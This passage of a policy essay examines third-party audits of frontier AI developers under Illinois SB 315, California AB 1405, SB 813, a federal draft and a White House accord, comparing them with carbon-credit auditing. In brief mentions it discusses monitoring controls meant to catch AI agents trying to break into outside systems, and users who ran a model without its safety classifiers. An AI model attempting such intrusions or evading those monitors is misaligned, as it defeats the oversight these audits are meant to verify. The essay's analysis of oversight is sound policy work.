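The safety framework is harder to audit. The act requires a developer to set thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, defined as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But the developer chooses those thresholds itself, and it can change its framework as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. An auditor could therefore find full compliance with a framework that would not control the risk. The auditor can recommend improvements,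 but its main conclusion is about whether the developer complied.

The Illinois auditor must conclude whether the developer has "substantially complied" and decide what counts as substantial, whereas Verra sets percentage limits on the errors its auditors may accept. The report must at least explain each deviation, so readers can form their own view. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for financial audits but mostly not for AI audits. AEF-1, for example, does not cover how to test a model.

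The law firm Cooley adds that auditors must be free of specified conflicts of interest. Being paid by the developer is almost certainly not one of them, since the act requires the developer to hire the auditor.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The two law firms differ on which version officials receive. Levi and colleagues write that the developer sends the redacted copy, while Cooley writes that it provides "the audit report", which suggests the full text. If officials receive only the redacted copy, nobody outside the company and its auditor will see all the evidence. Officials will have one other source to compare with the audit, because large developers must also send the agency, normally every three months, a summary of the risks from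 using their models internally.

A developer that fails to arrange the audit or publish the report faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For the smallest company covered, with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. A company might rather pay this than publish a damaging report. But Illinois officials would notice a missing report, because there are few large frontier developers and each must identify itself to the state. New York City officials have no list of the employers that use hiring software.

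Companies are more likely to try to influence what the report contains. Cooley warns developers that audits could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the duty begins. A trial gives the developer time to fix problems, which is good for safety, but it also lets the developer learn how strict a firm is before hiring it to write the public report. This resembles the "opinion shopping" that the Integrity Council's working group wants carbon registries to prevent.

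### California's register of auditors

California's frontier AI law requires developers to publish a safety framework but does not require an outside audit. AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, nevertheless covers auditors who check compliance with the state's AI rules. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts such an audit must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

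The law defines a covered audit as one that assesses controls needed to comply with state law. Auditors must tell the agency which California laws they work under, so a firm that audits only for compliance with Illinois law probably does not have to register. It is less clear whether the register will cover audits under the White House accord, since a company may use the same controls to meet both the accord and California law.

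To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits its contact details, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words and its standard operating procedure, from which it may redact trade secrets. The law requires an auditor's staff to be competent but doesn't require the agency to test them before listing the firm. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. Carbon auditors are screened more closely, since accreditation bodies assess their competence before they can work for Verra.

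Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate when someone reports misconduct. It can remove an auditor from the register, after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. But the auditor doesn't have to give its report to anyone except the company it audited, and a company that received an overly favourable report has no reason to complain. New York City's reliance on complaints about hiring software failed partly because job applicants knew too little to complain. AB 1405 does protect employees of an auditing firm who report their employer, and they are probably the most likely to know of a bad audit.

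The report must disclose more than most carbon audits do. The auditor must list anything within the audit's scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access it received. METR had to negotiate with Anthropic for the right to disclose such gaps. Levi and colleagues list no similar statement among the contents of the Illinois report, which the public will be able to read. A developer subject to both laws could commission one report that satisfies both, and the public would then learn about these gaps unless the developer redacted them.

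Legislators changed the rules on moving between auditors and AI companies before passing the bill.

| | Earlier draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the audited company | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Banned only while the person is taking part in the audit |
| Auditing a former employer | Banned for 12 months | Banned for 12 months if the person had a significant role in what the auditor is examining |
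| Start of registration | 2027 | 2029 |

Under the enacted law, an auditor could finish an audit on Friday and apply for a job at the company on Monday. An auditor who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid offending the company during the audit. A 12-month wait would not remove the temptation, but it would make the job less certain and more distant. The enacted law is stricter than the draft in one respect, because it bans seeking or negotiating a job during the audit, not just accepting one.

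A long ban would also make auditors harder to find, because few people can test frontier models and some would refuse audit work if it kept them out of the leading companies for a year. A compromise would be to apply the 12-month ban only to the people who lead an audit and sign its conclusions, since they have the most influence over the result.

AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating controls they helped design or operate, and from taking on a client if another interest would impair their independence. However, it states that reasonable pay for the audit is not in itself such an interest. The law therefore restricts most ties between auditor and client, but not the hope of being hired again, which Coglianese and Giles blame for lenient carbon audits.

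Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards, including the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. This arrangement may be no weaker than the one for other auditors, because an accountant could lose the licence needed for all public accounting work, while another auditor might lose only its place on the AI register. But the accountants' code was not written for frontier AI, and knowing how to examine a company's controls does not qualify someone to judge whether a model can help make a virus.

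### Private verifiers in SB 813 and the federal draft

Another California bill, SB 813, proposed giving private organisations more power. Its 2025 version would have let the state's attorney general approve them to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injuries. Supporters of this approach now call these organisations independent verification organisations.

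That protection would have made certificates valuable to AI developers, much as credits are valuable to carbon developers. AI developers would have had a reason to look for the certifier with the easiest requirements, and certifiers would have had a reason to compete for them. A 2025 state Senate analysis noted that the outside group sponsoring an early version hoped to become a certifier itself. The sponsor therefore stood to gain from the rules it was proposing, as C-Quest did when it helped develop the methodology for its own cookstoves. This doesn't show that the sponsor acted in bad faith, since people who know how to do such work often want to do it.

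The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The warning is general, but it applies to a system in which a certificate granted too leniently could weaken an injured person's case in court.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, combines independent verification with transparency rules and whistleblower protection. Airia, which sells AI software to businesses, says the draft would require large developers to be audited twice a year by a state-licensed verification organisation.

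According to Airia, the audits would cover transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. An auditor can check much of this from documents, but a developer could pass all three checks and still release a dangerous model. Two audits a year would suit fast-changing models better than the annual audit in Illinois, though a developer may release several models in six months. If a licence from any one state were enough, verification organisations could also apply in the state with the lowest requirements, just as carbon developers can choose among registries.

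Airia reports that the draft leaves most audit specifications undefined, and it expects the first audits in 18 to 24 months. It advises companies to start building compliance systems now. That advice may be sound, but Airia has a commercial interest in giving it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it calls for four layers of oversight:

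- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

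The companies agreed on dates in December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments, with SpaceX now in place of xAI.

| Due by | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
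| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls and try to convene the board's independent committee |

The companies have set no date for finishing the audits, and they are due to hire their auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply. In the carbon market, a methodology may be weak, but it exists before the auditor starts work.

The wording of those standards could determine whether a company passes its audit. Suppose a company promises that its monitoring will catch at least 95% of attempts by its AI agents to break into outside systems. An auditor stages 200 harmless attempts and the monitoring catches 178, or 89%, so the company fails. If the company had promised only "appropriate monitoring", the auditor could pass it on the same evidence.

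Hiring the auditor early could help if the auditor persuades the company to choose testable standards. But an auditor that helps write the standards may later be reluctant to call them inadequate. AB 1405 bars registered auditors from reviewing their own work, but the accord contains no similar rule. It would be safer for the company to publish its standards first, then agree on the scope of the audit.

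The accord is also less specific than SB 315 about who will read the results. The board committee will receive the auditor's report, but Mascellino mentions no duty to publish it or give it to the government. Customers may therefore learn that a company has hired an auditor but not what the auditor found.

### What the auditing firms want

Firms that want to do this work have asked for clearer rules. Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

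Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent reviews of the assessors' work. Desai also wants accreditation to be required where appropriate, reports that state what the assessor left out, and a process that smaller developers can afford. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so such rules could bring it business and exclude competitors. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but the criticisms may still be right.

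Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Such undercutting was a problem in Gujarat, where factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements cost. If every AI auditor had to perform certain tests, a careless firm could not win contracts by skipping them.

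Accreditation does less to reduce pressure from clients, as the record of Gujarat's licensed auditors showed. Disclosure is also limited, because readers who learned that the developer had paid Desai's hypothetical evaluator would know to be cautious, but not whether the payment had changed the report. Independent review of the assessors is the most promising of Desai's proposals, especially if the reviewers repeat some of the tests instead of only reading the paperwork.

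Accountants are already selling such assurance. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in October that the AICPA had partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Their joint offering combines technical tests of AI agents with SOC 2, the accountants' established examination of how a company protects customers' data. Desai notes that the tests are repeated every quarter as risks change, which would help keep certificates current. But the offering is aimed at business risks, such as an AI agent leaking a customer's records, so a company could pass without showing anything about biological weapons.

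In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition likewise expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. The comparison works well for checking compliance with written procedures, but less well for checking claims about what a model might do if someone misused it.

### Are standards premature?

Business critics of compulsory audits argue that standards are not ready. *Required Evaluations*, from the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, records an earlier round of this debate. The research group GovAI wanted outside audits of foundation models before and after release. BSA, a trade group for software companies, supported compulsory impact assessments, which companies can usually do themselves.

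The critics are right about much of the science. The Center for Democracy and Technology finds little agreement on which risks matter most or how they might arise. Two competent auditors could therefore test the same model for different things and reach opposite conclusions. If a law required them to certify the model as "safe," they would have to claim more than they can know, and companies could still advertise the certification.

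But the objection applies less to some checks than to others. An auditor can already find out whether a company reported an incident on time, ran the tests its framework promised, or left some users outside its safeguards. Finding the 50,000 people who could use Claude without its blocking classifiers, for example, did not require an agreed theory of catastrophic risk. Illinois could start with such checks and leave broader judgements for later.

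Waiting also slows learning, because auditors find out which methods work partly by trying them. The objection is strongest when a certificate gives a company legal protection, as the early version of SB 813 would have, because a mistaken certificate could then harm people who never relied on it. The objection is weaker for a report that only describes what the auditor tested and found.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

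The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes taking the choice of auditor away from the developer. The policy research group wants a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors against minimum standards, and the government to oversee them directly. AI companies that opted in would pay a fee to fund the system. When one needed an audit, the clearinghouse would act as a neutral intermediary and assign an accredited firm.

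Assignment and shared funding were part of the Gujarat experiment, but the federation's four main recommendations leave out the experiment's third part, a second team that repeats some of the measurements. "Neutral" assignment also need not be random. If clearinghouse officials choose the firms, companies may try to influence the choice, which would be harder with a lottery.

Shared funding would change an auditor's incentives. Suppose six developers each spend $5 million a year on audits. If a developer hires its auditor directly and drops it for being too strict, the auditor loses $5 million. Now suppose the developers instead pay the same amounts into a clearinghouse, which divides the work equally among five firms.

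$30 million / 5 = $6 million per firm

If one developer leaves because of a strict audit, $25 million remains, or $5 million per firm. The strict auditor loses only $1 million, a fifth as much as before. But the other four firms also lose $1 million each, so they may pressure the strict one. The clearinghouse loses a sixth of its income, which could make it reluctant to upset its members. An opt-in fee therefore makes an auditor's income depend less on how strict it is, but doesn't remove the dependence.

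Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a similar fund under an independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society. This structure is partly meant to reduce the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool their money. Assessors would need good security and a record of finding weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them. The fund would approve a set of evaluation methods and update it as the technology changed.

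One objection to both plans is that a developer may know better than an outside body which auditor understands its systems. A cybersecurity firm should not end up testing a model's knowledge of biological viruses. The clearinghouse could keep a separate list of firms for each subject, but some lists would be very short. If only two firms could test for biological risks, a lottery would assign a developer the same firm as the year before half the time. The firm would have less reason to please the developer than if it depended on being rehired, but the firm and the developer would still get to know each other well.

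Secrecy is a harder objection. A developer would have to open its records to a firm it had not chosen, perhaps one that had audited a rival the month before. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's study because that evidence could help other developers, and the company would presumably worry even more about an auditor that moved between developers. Auditors could work only on the developer's premises and take no files away, although they would still remember what they had read. Developers might also need the right to refuse an auditor on security grounds. To stop them from using this right to avoid strict firms, the clearinghouse could allow one refusal per audit and publish how often each developer refused.

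Another risk is capture, in which an organisation comes to serve the interests it is supposed to oversee. The federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence, so it wants private auditors to do the technical work under government supervision. But a president who could pressure an agency could also pressure a federal clearinghouse, for example to send friendly auditors to a favoured company. A non-profit would be harder for the White House to influence, but perhaps easier for the companies that fund it. Either body would be easier to trust if it assigned audit firms by lottery and published the results.

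Congress could deal with the opt-in problem by making the fee compulsory. Illinois already has a model in SB 315, which lets the state's emergency management agency charge all large frontier developers a share of the cost of administering the act. Illinois could amend the law to collect auditors' fees the same way, so that a developer that disliked its audit could not stop paying.
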